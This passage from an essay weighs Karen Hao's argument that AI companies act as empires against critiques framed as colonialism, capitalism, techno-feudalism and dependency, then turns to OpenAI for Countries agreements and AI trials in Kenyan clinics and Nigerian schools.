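The technical basis was a set of regularities called scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020. A language model gets better at predicting text as its builders increase its adjustable values, training data and computation. The improvement is much less than proportional to the increase, although Deck describes it as proportional. In the 2020 paper, the prediction error *L* fell with computation *C* roughly as *L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, provided that the model and its training data grew to match. Ten times the computation therefore cut the error by about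 11 per cent, and cutting it by another 11 per cent required a further tenfold increase. Small reductions in error can bring large gains in what a model can do, so a company that wants steady progress and has no better method must keep multiplying its resources. Hao writes that, by one measure, GPT-4 was reportedly over fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, which OpenAI had released five years before.

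She connects a decision in San Francisco with a labeller in Nairobi by explaining that using more data brought in more unchecked text, so more people were paid to filter the results. The increase in computation also required more data centres.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and later merged its AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. Meta turned from virtual worlds to AI products. The most telling example in the book's prologue comes from the Chinese company Baidu, where one line of AI research displaced another. Employees working on drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips so that colleagues could build a chatbot.

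Hao argues that none of this was inevitable. She told Mashable that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown the spending to be unnecessary by reaching similar performance for far less money. Critics suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training its model partly on the output of OpenAI's. Hao replies that OpenAI could have distilled its own models. But distillation requires a strong model to learn from, so somebody has to pay to build that one first. She also cites DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed relatively few chips. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be immensely useful, but it can't replace a model that writes code, translates and answers questions. Whether society should do without such models depends more on what people want from AI than on engineering.

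It is also uncertain how much the race to scale depended on OpenAI. In 2017, Baidu researchers published similar scaling results and Google engineers invented the transformer, the design GPT models use. Somebody else might have made the same bet a little later. Deck adds that Silicon Valley worshipped scale long before OpenAI's bet, when companies such as Facebook and Netflix pursued users in every country. Hao's claim is safest when limited to timing and tone. OpenAI made the race start sooner and run faster, and Dessewffy finds her persuasive on how an early choice came to constrain everybody, including OpenAI.

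### Rival companies and an American empire

The race also explains why Hao stopped describing the industry as one empire and came to treat each company as its own. A single empire would not need to prove itself better than rivals, but OpenAI began as a rejection of Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a competitor.

The change weakens the comparison with empires, because the companies depend on one another in ways that rival empires seldom did. For years OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. According to Deck's summary, Altman sometimes phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, every day to beg for more computing power. This reliance makes OpenAI look more like a dependent ally than a sovereign.

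Hao places the United States above the companies. She told Hendrix that the idea of America as an empire is an undertone of the book, never stated outright, and that she now sees corporate empires and a state empire allied and using each other. She has called the companies missionaries whom Washington can send abroad. A good deal of evidence shows that the companies and the government are close. Altman announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, at the White House in January 2025. That May he joined President Trump in the Gulf while OpenAI was offering to build "democratic AI" for foreign governments. Trump later signed an order against state-level AI regulation. Hao notes that the Biden administration had also opened federal land to data centres, so the policy is not limited to one president.

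However, governments often have close relations with their leading industries, including oil companies and aircraft makers. To support the imperial reading, Hao would need to show that other countries lose control of their own affairs through these deals. The Gulf states are a poor example because they are rich and have other possible partners.

By May 2026 Hao's emphasis had shifted again. She told Cadwalladr that empires need the resources they claim, so people can weaken them by withholding those resources. Protesters in the United States had stalled more than $100 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, and OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora. Hao attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power, nervous investors and flat usage, and credited all three to grassroots action. The protests fit her description, but flat usage probably does not, since people may ignore a product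 without resisting anyone, and colonial subjects usually could not end a policy by ignoring it.

### Other writers on AI and empire

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) described much of the extraction behind AI before ChatGPT existed. Crawford followed AI's supply chain through a lithium mine in Nevada, Amazon's warehouses and datasets that researchers had assembled without consent. She also compared TrueTime, Google's system for synchronizing its clocks around the world, with colonial efforts to control time. She says little about OpenAI's race, which suggests that the extraction did not depend on it.

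In "AI Empire" (2023), Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian use "empire" in the singular to mean a global order that no company rules. They trace it to racial capitalism, white supremacy, patriarchy and coloniality, and say it works through extraction, automation, surveillance, containment and the sorting of people into fixed categories. They conclude that reform from within will fail. Hao is much less radical. She told The Intercept that she hopes public pressure will reduce the companies from empires to ordinary businesses with useful products, which would leave most of the system Tacheva and Ramasubramanian describe in place.

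Rachel Adams's *The New Empire of AI* is about inequality between countries. Its introduction is called "The AI Divide", and the book covers the spread of technology as well as the division of labour. In her view, a country can suffer by being left out of AI, while the people Hao describes mostly suffer from being drawn into it. Nick Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* is about the contest among large technology companies, and between the United States and China, for control of AI and the profits from it. It is the closest of these books to Hao's picture of rival powers, although Srnicek approaches the subject through the economics of platforms and is less interested in colonial history.

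Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, makes no argument about empire, but Hagey had Altman's cooperation and still reached conclusions about him similar to Hao's. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, reports that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's. Both describe colleagues who thought Altman misled them, a complaint central to the board's failed attempt to remove him in 2023. Hagey found the same complaint at Loopt, Altman's first company, where senior managers told the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* says the biography felt at times like an attempt to profit from a famous name before any bubble burst.

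### From one company to an industry

Hagey's findings complicate Hao's argument. If Altman behaved this way at a small location-sharing start-up, some of what went wrong at OpenAI may be due to him and so not apply to its rivals. Hao told Cadwalladr that replacing a bad leader with a good one would not help, because the fault lies in a structure that lets a few people decide for billions who cannot hold them to account. That is reasonable, but her book spends many pages on personality. An admiring reader's forum post, *Sam Altman’s track record of manipulation*, described the book as half "hitpiece" on OpenAI's culture and half an argument about empires.

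Her sources are lopsided in the same way. She interviewed more than twice as many people from OpenAI as from the other five companies together, so she can document what OpenAI's leaders said to one another far better than what Google's or Anthropic's leaders said. Her evidence about land and water has the opposite bias, since the proposed data centres in Chile and Uruguay that she describes in most detail were Google's. The Chilean plan was older than ChatGPT, and her reporting on face data in South Africa and the dispute over Gebru's paper also predate the race. These cases support the charge against the industry without generalising from OpenAI, but they are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's choices produced the industry's conduct. Hao told C-VILLE Weekly that ChatGPT stood for a kind of AI development that made the industry's neocolonial side "so much worse", which describes the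 acceleration of an existing problem.

Shared suppliers give Hao a better basis for extending her argument from OpenAI to other companies. Sama had moderated content for Facebook before it filtered text for OpenAI, and Scale AI sells data work to many developers. Where firms buy the same labour on the same terms, evidence about one is partly evidence about the others. Her claims about beliefs and secrecy are harder to generalise. Microsoft became rich without promising a new stage of human evolution, and Meta and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download and study, which loosens their control over knowledge. All five imperial features are visible at OpenAI, but the case for every other company has to be made feature by feature, which Hao does only in part.

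Most reviewers liked the book, and it won the National Book Critics Circle award for non-fiction. *The new imperialism* (2025), in South Africa's Daily Maverick, adopted the book's thesis outright. Tim Wu called it "excellent and deeply reported" in a New York Times review quoted by Penguin Random House. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* praised Hao's clarity and criticized only her remedies, which it found rudimentary. The Intercept and Mashable both interviewed Hao, and both disclosed that The Intercept and Mashable's owner were suing OpenAI over training data.

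Transformer's review was much harsher. It called the reporting exemplary but the arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy". It complained that Hao dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence, although OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do. As a result, it said, she never considers what such a system would change. This objection has become stronger as models have taken on longer and harder work. The review also said that Hao ignores the long-run gains in health and living standards from technology, and it found her comparisons with slavery distasteful, especially one with the cotton gin, the machine that made American plantation slavery more profitable. Hao deserves some defence here, because the cotton gin shows how an invention can strengthen an existing unjust system, and one can say so without equating data work with slavery. But a writer who repeats such comparisons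 for hundreds of pages risks making readers think she is equating the two.

Dessewffy questions Hao's central concept of empire. He points out that the book's only explicit historical parallel is the East India Company, and that even this is sketchy. He leaves open whether Hao has identified a new form of empire or given a more dramatic name to the familiar workings of digital capitalism.

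## The objection that this is capitalism, not empire

The historian Quinn Slobodian doubts that the word "empire" explains much about technology companies. In *Digital Bandung*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, he does prefer it to the language of earlier critics of Silicon Valley. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, they mostly wrote about mind control and compared phone users to pigeons in a behaviourist's box. Talk of empire instead raises questions of power, land and energy, and Slobodian accepts that it can mobilise people against real injustices. But he thinks the critics who use it poorly understand what empires were like. His title refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where 29 Asian and African governments, most of them newly independent, discussed how to avoid domination by either superpower.

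### State power and company power

Most historians think empires no longer exist, and Slobodian dates their end to the wave of independence after the Second World War. He describes them as mainly state projects. Chartered companies did much of the early conquering, but most scholars think governments had replaced them by the late nineteenth century.

This objection applies only partly to Hao's version of the charge, because her model, the East India Company, comes from the early period and her account already gives the US government a large role. The objection is stronger against any claim that a frontier developer is already an empire without a state behind it.

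Slobodian also points out that companies have long had this kind of power across borders. During the Cold War, critics complained of "coca-colonization" in Western Europe and of the tyre company Firestone's "empire of rubber" in Liberia. Governments of poorer countries worried that a policy American firms disliked would drive away investment or even provoke a proxy military intervention. States have also kept more control over the internet than early enthusiasts expected, and have become better at blocking services and coercing providers. In Slobodian's reading, even Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) uses "empire" for what are really three varieties of digital capitalism, in the United States, the European Union and China.

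These precedents show that the problem is not new, but they don't settle whether to call it capitalism or empire. Many people thought Firestone's power in Liberia was imperial, and they may have been right.

### What colonial subjects could see

People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, but data collection is mostly invisible to the people it affects, and somebody else often has to reveal it to them. Slobodian therefore thinks the analogy depends on the contested notion of internalised oppression, in which people come to accept their own subordination. Couldry's argument that centuries of capitalism have accustomed people to contracts is close to that notion. Slobodian accepts that the subordination sometimes becomes visible, for example when somebody loses a job because of an AI assessment tool.

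His point holds for tracking, but much less for the rest of AI's supply chain. Mophat Okinyi knew what he was reading in Kenya and how many items he had to finish each month. People who live beside a data centre with its own gas generators can notice the pollution without a scholar's help, and Slobodian lists such pollution among the more tangible injustices. The objection therefore weakens the data colonialism thesis more than the AI empire thesis.

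### Compradors and exchange

Slobodian thinks total domination from a single centre, which is how many critics imagine empire, better describes the nation-state. Empires wanted the largest return for the smallest outlay, so they relied on compradors (local middlemen who found the goods colonisers wanted) and on local rulers who governed for them. Couldry and Mejias do mention go-betweens, chiefly interpreters who cooperated for fear of something worse. Slobodian answers that co-opting local people was the basis of colonial rule throughout its history, not a brief early stage.

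Colonisers also traded, offering goods that local people wanted because they were scarce or technologically advanced. Silver from Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered largely because China wanted it and had little interest in other European commodities. Sugar, tea and coffee went to workers in England and France. Slobodian does not present this trade as fair, and he includes enslaved people in what colonisers took. He thinks the critics leave out a similar exchange today, in which users get real pleasure and convenience from their devices. Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience", but if the benefits are partly real, some users may not want to be liberated.

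Critics of AI companies could use much of this history. If empires normally worked through paid intermediaries and supplied some things their subjects wanted, then a relationship can be imperial even when it involves a signed contract or a useful chatbot. An outsourcing firm that recruits in Nairobi for a client in San Francisco looks rather like a comprador. But the history does count against any account in which companies gain and everyone else only loses.

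### Pensions and "digital creoles"

Slobodian's most original point is that many users also profit from the big technology companies. More than half of Americans own shares in them, directly or through pensions and retirement funds, whereas few native peoples held shares in the companies that dispossessed them. He therefore suggests calling users "digital creoles", meaning people who are both exploited and beneficiaries, rather than "the native peoples now", as Zuboff does.

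He explains the word using the example of settlers who intermarried with Indigenous people. He also draws on the political scientist Benedict Anderson, who argued that creoles in Latin America were among the first modern nationalists. Anderson mainly meant people of European descent born in the Americas, who ranked above the Indigenous majority but below officials sent from Spain. That sense better fits a Californian with a retirement account, who gains from the work of labellers in Kenya but has no more influence over OpenAI than they do.

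A stake in the profits does not give savers a say in decisions, as Slobodian recognises when he mentions the special share classes that let some founders keep control. Share ownership is also very unequal, so a typical saver's gain may be small. Slobodian also limits his claim to the Global North. The claim is a good reason to doubt that everyone is colonised, but it does not apply to workers who have no pension invested in Nvidia.

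### What came after empire

Hao likes to end her talks with the line "when people rise, empires fall". Slobodian calls this misleading, because empires fell for many reasons besides mass revolt, and sovereign states usually replaced them. In the 1970s and 1980s, Latin American governments campaigned prominently for a New International Economic Order. They also wanted a matching order for information that would end the industrial countries' control of cables, news agencies and televised entertainment. A present-day equivalent would be a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" of governments that can use the sovereignty they formally have. Slobodian's main example is Brazil, which took legal action against Elon Musk's X and has promoted domestic data centres.

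Slobodian offers two reasons why critics of digital empires seldom ask for this. China has gone furthest towards digital independence, but has suppressed political freedom while doing so. Many critics also agree with Quijano that formal independence left colonial hierarchies intact, so a new local elite could simply take over the data. Slobodian suggests thinking about class instead. Gig workers who meet online learn to deal with the platforms together, and engineers at Google and Meta have opposed their employers' Pentagon contracts. He also mentions strikes, worker-owned platforms and data trusts, which would manage data on behalf of the people it comes from.

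The contrast between states and uprisings is slightly overstated. Independence movements in India and Algeria mobilised huge numbers of people to win a state. Residents who stall a data centre still need a public authority to set lasting rules on water or power. Hao and Slobodian could support many of the same protests and differ only on what the protesters should demand.

### The reply from Couldry and Mejias

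In their essay of 1 December 2026, Couldry and Mejias agree with Slobodian that capitalism "remains the world-ordering mode of production". They say they aim to trace the colonial continuities that produced its present stage, and they reject the idea that the present is a poor copy of the past. They also think it crucial to distinguish colonialism from empire, which they associate with political structures. This distinction could help them answer him, because much of his history is about how empires governed, while their thesis is about the seizure of assets and the mindset that excuses it.

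They portray him as seeing only plain capitalism, which is not quite fair, because he borrows the concepts of the comprador, the creole and "counter-colonization" from colonial history and wants critics to use that history better.

After this concession the two sides are fairly close. Both believe that AI companies pursue profit within capitalism, but they disagree about whether colonial history helps to explain where the companies get their assets. Couldry supports the colonial view with the good example of a musician who proudly puts a song online. She is not under surveillance and has no employer, yet a developer can still train a model on the song. Theories of surveillance or of wage labour don't describe her position well. "Colonialism" might, though so would "unpaid copying", which has fewer historical associations.

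Couldry also thinks people can imagine the end of colonialism more easily than the end of capitalism, because many countries have thrown off colonial rule. That is a reason to use the word "colonialism" in a campaign, but it doesn't make the word any more accurate.

### Feudalism as a rival metaphor

Other critics argue that big technology companies live off rents and dependence as feudal lords did, an idea called "techno-feudalism" and associated with the economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand. In his 2022 article *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that such language has shock value but reveals "intellectual weakness", as if the left could no longer explain capitalism without making it sound like a perversion.

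He starts from a Marxist distinction. A feudal lord openly took part of the harvest under threat of force. A capitalist hires people who are formally free but must work to live, and the wage contract hides how much of the value they produce goes to the employer. By this standard, data collection looks more capitalist than colonial because of the invisibility Slobodian notices in it.

However, Marxists disagree about whether capitalism also needs open seizure. The historian Robert Brenner argued that capitalism grows through competition and innovation, and that conquest and looting are not part of how it normally works. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein thought rich countries taking wealth from poor ones was central to capitalism from the start. Couldry and Mejias are much closer to Wallerstein. If he was right, "capitalism, not colonialism" is a false choice, because colonial seizure would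 be part of how capitalism works.

Morozov finds Wallerstein's kind of view messier but more convincing. He still warns against stretching the idea of dispossession. David Harvey's "accumulation by dispossession", which partly gave rise to the term "data colonialism", covered Ponzi schemes, raids on pension funds and the music industry's treatment of musicians. A concept that includes nearly every way of making money without hiring someone doesn't distinguish much.

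Morozov also rejects Zuboff's view that Google's profits come mainly from its users' data, and compares Google with Spotify. Spotify collects plenty of data about its listeners, but it spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018 and lost $810 million in 2020. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $41 billion that year. He attributes much of the difference to Google not paying for most of the pages it indexes. The comparison is rough, since search and music are different businesses. But it suggests that the profit comes from unpaid authors and publishers, which is close to the complaint writers and artists now make about AI training.

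Morozov repeated his case in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025, and Durand (2025) summarises it in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* before replying. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and were fighting price wars over AI services. Morozov argues that lazy landlords wouldn't invest and compete like this, and he sees the companies as ordinary capitalists selling a kind of machinery to other firms.

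Durand answers that feudal lords also competed, by building castles and fighting wars. He says private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States never recovered from its collapse after 2008, and that productivity growth has slowed since the mid-1990s. He believes payments to technology companies are part of the reason. His figures stop in 2024, early in the AI boom, and he admits that inequality, finance and government policy also affect investment and productivity, so the figures are weak evidence of the companies' effect. He is more persuasive on the dependence of countries that do not control their own digital systems, where he sees "a new kind of colonisation" that combines uneven development with political subordination.

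The economist Cecilia Rikap describes how companies can depend on each other in this way. According to Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of her book *The Rulers*, Microsoft, Google and Amazon control "ecosystems" of smaller organisations that they do not own, whereas IBM tried to dominate its industry by doing its research in-house. Control without ownership is a familiar subject in business economics, but it also resembles the delegated rule that Slobodian finds in real empires.

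### The objection from Indigenous land

Scholars of colonialism resist loose uses of the word for their own reasons. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, insist that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life. They wrote about American education, where people had begun to speak of decolonising schools or students' thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous peoples. They argue that such language lets the descendants of settlers feel innocent while they keep the land.

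Tuck and Yang call one metaphorical use of colonization "colonial equivocation". The statement "we are all colonized" may be true, they write, but it implies that none of us are settlers. A Californian who says that Instagram has colonised her is an example, since she probably lives on land that settlers took from somebody else. *Decolonial AI*, which asks researchers to improve their own practice, also uses "decolonial" in a way that Tuck and Yang would probably reject.

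Critics often use Tuck and Yang to argue that loose talk of colonialism trivializes past violence, a worry that also prompted Hao's 2022 caveat. Tuck and Yang are more concerned that, in the present, a metaphor can take the place of a demand for land.

But they would not join Slobodian in replacing "colonialism" with "capitalism". They say colonialism is not just a symptom of capitalism, and cite Chinese rule in Tibet as colonialism by a communist state. Their definition of external colonialism includes the removal of water, genetic material and the minerals used in high-tech devices. By that definition, some of AI's supply chain could be colonial in the full sense, particularly a mine or data centre on Indigenous land, but clicking "Accept" would not be.

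### Footprints and dependency

The sociologist Paola Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, tries to make such claims easier to check. She regards "extraction" as a broad metaphor that is "difficult to operationalize", or turn into something researchers can observe. She instead proposes the "dual footprint" as a way to record where AI's demand for materials and labour has effects, and on whom. She applies it to two sets of countries.

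Argentina sells lithium and data work to the United States. It has about 20 per cent of the world's known lithium resources, but economic instability has discouraged investment in local processing, so it mostly exports the raw material. The country had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. Many of its data workers are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job and want to earn dollars. The platforms pay little and offer no protection, so workers can do this work only because their main employers provide security. Tubaro calls this free-riding on the Argentine economy.

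Madagascar is much poorer. Its nickel and cobalt go largely to East Asia, while its data workers mostly serve clients in France, the former colonial ruler. In 2021 mining supplied 32.2 per cent of the country's exports but only 1.07 per cent of government revenue. Small local firms hire the data workers. Nine in ten of these workers are under 35, and three quarters have degrees. Many live with their parents because the pay doesn't cover the cost of living in the capital. Promotion is difficult because French clients keep control of the work or give middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa.

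Tubaro connects these cases to dependency theory, which holds that unequal exchange with richer countries keeps poorer ones from developing. Suppliers join the AI industry but remain too weak to claim much of the value. This explanation covers both cases, whereas colonial history fits Madagascar, which France ruled, better than Argentina, which the United States never ruled.

Tubaro has not yet measured the footprint she describes. Official statistics do not separate out data work, and most lithium goes into batteries for cars and other products that have little to do with AI. She acknowledges the lack of detailed figures and presents the study as a pilot. A fuller calculation is possible for single systems. She cites researchers who found that running one generative AI service for a year required as much metal and minerals as making 5,659 smartphones, nearly all of it for users' devices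 and web servers. The free-riding argument also needs a comparison with what would happen without the data work, because parents in Antananarivo might then have to support a graduate even more.

Other researchers still find extraction a useful idea. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, web traffic and clients' instructions. Posada's work came to centre on Venezuela, and he argues that AI depends on existing social inequality and on differences in power between countries. Tubaro, who builds on his earlier research, would agree with most of that. She mainly adds practical proposals. She wants AI developers to report how many data workers they use, where these people live, what instructions they receive and what they earn. She also suggests adapting French and German laws that make large companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers.

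### What each concept predicts

Any of the four concepts could describe a graduate in Antananarivo who labels images for a French start-up, but they lead to different expectations about her situation. If her employer could raise its prices and start selling its own AI products, dependency theory would fit her case poorly. If she had several good offers and still chose this job, "colonialism" would be hard to defend.

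| Concept | Who consents | Who gains | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonialism | People may click or sign, but the taking does not depend on their agreement | A small elite that controls the assets | Stop the taking and return land, data or control |
| Empire | Local intermediaries agree to terms, while most people below them have no say | The ruling power and its local partners | Self-government, usually through a sovereign state |
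| Capitalism | Workers and users agree, often for lack of a better option | Shareholders, including pension savers, with some benefit to users | Regulation, taxes, unions and shared ownership |
| Dependency | Governments and suppliers in poorer countries agree from a weak bargaining position | Mostly firms in the leading countries | Local industry, and laws that make buyers bear the social costs |

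## The developers' case: voluntary exchange and wide benefit

Frontier developers seldom answer the colonial critique by name, but OpenAI's publications contain the main parts of a reply. People choose to use its products, and many pay nothing for them. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. When OpenAI (2025) launched its national partnership programme, OpenAI for Countries, it wrote that many countries had asked for help in building AI infrastructure. If both sides expect to gain and either can leave, the relationship is usually called trade.

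OpenAI also argues that countries should not miss out on AI. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the programme, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries may pull ahead while others fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". Research on earlier technologies gives him some support. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person to differences in adoption. The exact share is uncertain because poverty also causes late adoption, but it is hard to name a country that grew rich by avoiding new technology.

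Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap had grown since the first half of the year. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) is more hopeful. It compares countries by how much reasoning the model does for each user, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. But these figures cover only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, or roughly 15 per cent of Pakistan's output per person. OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much Pakistan's wider population uses AI.

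Even if users and governments choose AI, critics can object that many other people never did. Writers did not agree to have their work copied as training data, and developers defend that copying separately, as fair use. Defenders of data work usually say it pays better than the local alternatives, and defenders of data centres usually say the centres bring taxes and jobs. Trade does not rule out empire either, because colonisers also sold people things they wanted, as Slobodian points out.

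### What a government gets and what OpenAI asks

OpenAI's original offer had four main parts: help building data centres inside the country, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, continued work on security, and a national start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. Local data centres are meant to help a country control its own data. In January 2026 OpenAI added programmes for schools, health, job skills, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-ups, so a country can now join without building anything.

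OpenAI said in 2025 that, in return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, its infrastructure project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". In a document on security, OpenAI lists three principles for the programme, the first of which is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". It also says that nobody will gain access to its internal systems and models without its direct approval. There are good reasons to guard the models from thieves and hostile governments, but the rule means that a host that owns the building still does not control the models, which are the most valuable thing in it.

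OpenAI presents all this as a choice between political systems. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) also writes of ensuring that AI around the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Hao counts such appeals to a worse rival among the marks of empire.

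Marietje Schaake, a technology policy fellow at Stanford, attacked the offer in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. She noted that the first deal was with the United Arab Emirates, which the democracy monitor Freedom House scores at 18 out of 100. She also doubted the promise of data sovereignty, because the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad. Her word for this, "backdoor", is too strong for a law that works through warrants and subpoenas, but US investigators can still demand data that an American company keeps in a local data centre.

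Schaake worries more that the US government could switch off a country's AI. In March 2025, Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar while the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to negotiate. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Neither case involved OpenAI, but they show that anyone who relies on an American supplier can end up depending on the American government too.

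### The agreements so far

So far, OpenAI has signed up mostly countries that are in little danger of the exclusion Osborne describes. In January 2026 it listed 11 partner countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. By its figures, they had more than 350 million people and a combined output of about $15.4 trillion, or about $44,000 a person. That is around three times the world average, and Argentina is the only one the World Bank does not class as high-income. OpenAI's education programme reaches somewhat further. Its first eight partners included Jordan and Kazakhstan, and OpenAI has since announced a deal with Armenia, but none of the eight was in sub-Saharan Africa.

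The deals vary widely. OpenAI says that every secondary school in Estonia has ChatGPT Edu and that over 60 per cent of teachers use it weekly. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus. In November Abu Dhabi signed four agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the emirate is also starting a pilot in which AI helps check food imports against regulations, while officials make the final decisions.

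Chile signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, calls it non-binding and notes that a US Commerce Department programme for promoting American AI abroad backs it. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text, and Grupo de Diarios América carries its article as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will explore using ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in government, and will train civil servants and support start-ups. The agreement does not require Chile to buy anything or OpenAI to invest. However, OpenAI's staff will attend monthly working meetings with the science ministry, so the company will know more than its competitors about what the state might buy.

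The agreement leaves the handling of data to later contracts. Gael Yeomans, a left-wing member of Congress, asked whether OpenAI will have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prominent computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with so few ethics. Eduardo Cretton, a conservative congressman, congratulated the minister and suggested that the critics preferred a slow bureaucracy that sends people from one office to another. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, warns that the rush to modernise could give a corporation too much influence over priorities that the public should set. "Conquest" is a poor word for the agreement because Chile can drop it without penalty, but a minister's signature is weak evidence that citizens have agreed to the use of their records.

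Two of the largest building projects have not gone to plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* described plans for up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. In April the company paused the project until regulation and energy costs improved, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* had set a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as an early customer. OpenAI never concluded that agreement, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft rented the capacity instead. Britain's problem was a lack of investment from OpenAI, which is hardly what people mean by colonisation, though the pause does show that OpenAI could walk away more easily than Britain could.

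Other developers have made similar deals. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Rwanda in February 2026 that covers health, education and the public sector. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programme to bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, into El Salvador's public schools, and describes Nvidia's work on national AI infrastructure in more than ten countries.

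### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Much of the developers' case depends on whether AI helps people in poorer countries. The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each stage in the background, but the officer makes all the decisions. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

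*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Seven of the eighteen authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill in missing details may improve the notes more than the care.

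*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test and has no authors from OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

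Reviewers were considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, and the model cost four cents a patient. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, perhaps partly because officers often disregarded the tool's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed fewer than 200 in full. Treatment failures were also rare, and Epocrates notes that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest gains.

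Some patients may still benefit greatly. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool alerted her to a child's condition she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. OpenAI's newer models are also far more capable than GPT-4o, although a better model won't help much if officers ignore its warnings.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result in education, from a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. Researchers randomly offered secondary school students six weeks of teacher-guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On a broader test that included digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.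 The researchers equated the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because students there learn little in an ordinary year. Because the comparison group had no extra sessions, the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of more time with a teacher.

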